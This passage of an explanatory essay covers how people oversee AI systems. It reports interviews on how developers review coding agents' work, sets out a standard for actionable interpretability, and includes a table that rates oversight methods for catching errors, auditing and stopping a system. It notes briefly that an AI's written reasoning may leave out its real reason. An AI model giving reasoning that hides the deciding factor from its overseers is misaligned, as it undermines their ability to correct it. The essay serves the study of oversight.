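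Developers did much of the work before the agent began the task. They wrote standing instructions and restricted what the agent could do, and one kept a list of things it must never delete. Then they drafted a plan with the agent and divided the job into pieces small enough to test separately. Few watched the agent work, and most never went out of their way to read its reasoning. One said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between". Another found that redirecting an agent halfway through did not get it back on track, so he stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

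When they reviewed the results afterwards, they took shortcuts. Many assumed that the agent had followed the plan, so they judged the plan instead of the code. They accepted code that passed its tests, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent most in areas they knew least. One had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when the agents agreed, although both can make the same mistake. There were exceptions, including a developer who read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know what the code did.

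Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody could read everything an agent produces. London defends a similar practice, relying on tested performance without an explanation, and it suits programming well. A developer can run the code repeatedly and usually learns within minutes whether it works, provided the tests cover what matters. Ana's bank, by contrast, cannot find out whether she would have repaid a loan it refused.

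Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to check only the result. When an agent works alone for hours, someone may have to monitor it in case it needs to be stopped.

### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the actions it makes possible. They call a finding actionable if it informs a decision that people would not otherwise have made and that has an aim beyond interpretability, such as making a model safer. They ask how precisely the researchers specify the action and whether anyone has tested it, preferably against simple alternatives such as a better prompt. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the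 submitted papers drew a complaint from at least one reviewer about a lack of actionable results.

David Bau, a computer scientist, defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can predict which methods will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and don't require every paper to be useful immediately. An overseer can't wait for useful methods, because she has to decide about the case in front of her. The table applies Orgad and colleagues' standard to the four oversight tasks.

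| Task | Named concepts | Sparse autoencoder | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch an error in one case | Good, if she can check each concept against the file and corrections work | Poor, since labels are rough and reading them takes training | Good for leads, which she must check against the documents |
| Justify or contest a decision | Possible, if little of the output bypasses the names | No | No, because the real reason may be missing |
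| Audit the whole model | Good for concepts on the list, after a test for leakage | Can raise suspicions but cannot rule anything out | Can be searched for warning signs across many cases, with the same limit |
| Stop the system | Seldom needed | Possible as an alarm, if tests show that it is reliable | A dangerous plan is a good reason to stop, but a harmless one is no reason to relax |

The second row is the most demanding because American and European law both require the real reasons, so fluent reasoning that leaves out the deciding factor would satisfy neither.

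An auditor who can't read the model can still test it, as the Dutch auditors did, by changing the inputs and comparing outcomes between groups. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American law rely on such tests when a government agency uses AI. Courts would ask whether the agency had audited the system against set standards, and the agency would have to keep a file on the system's purpose, evaluation and versions. A large enough change to the model would count as a change to the rule it applies. Caputo describes being understandable to overseers as a precondition for accountability, which also requires someone with the power to act on what they learn.

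Ana's bank could avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to read her documents and fill in the three variables, each with a link to its source page, such as "Missed payments: 1 (March statement, page 4)". The original formula would then calculate the score. This is a concept bottleneck with definite values and a readable second step. Orgad and colleagues describe a similar system that combines GPT-4 with written rules to extract clinical data. Radiologists felt able to use it while keeping oversight. The bank would lose whatever else the language model might have picked up from the letter, such as Ana's claim that the bank booked her payment late, so the officer would have to read the letter herself.
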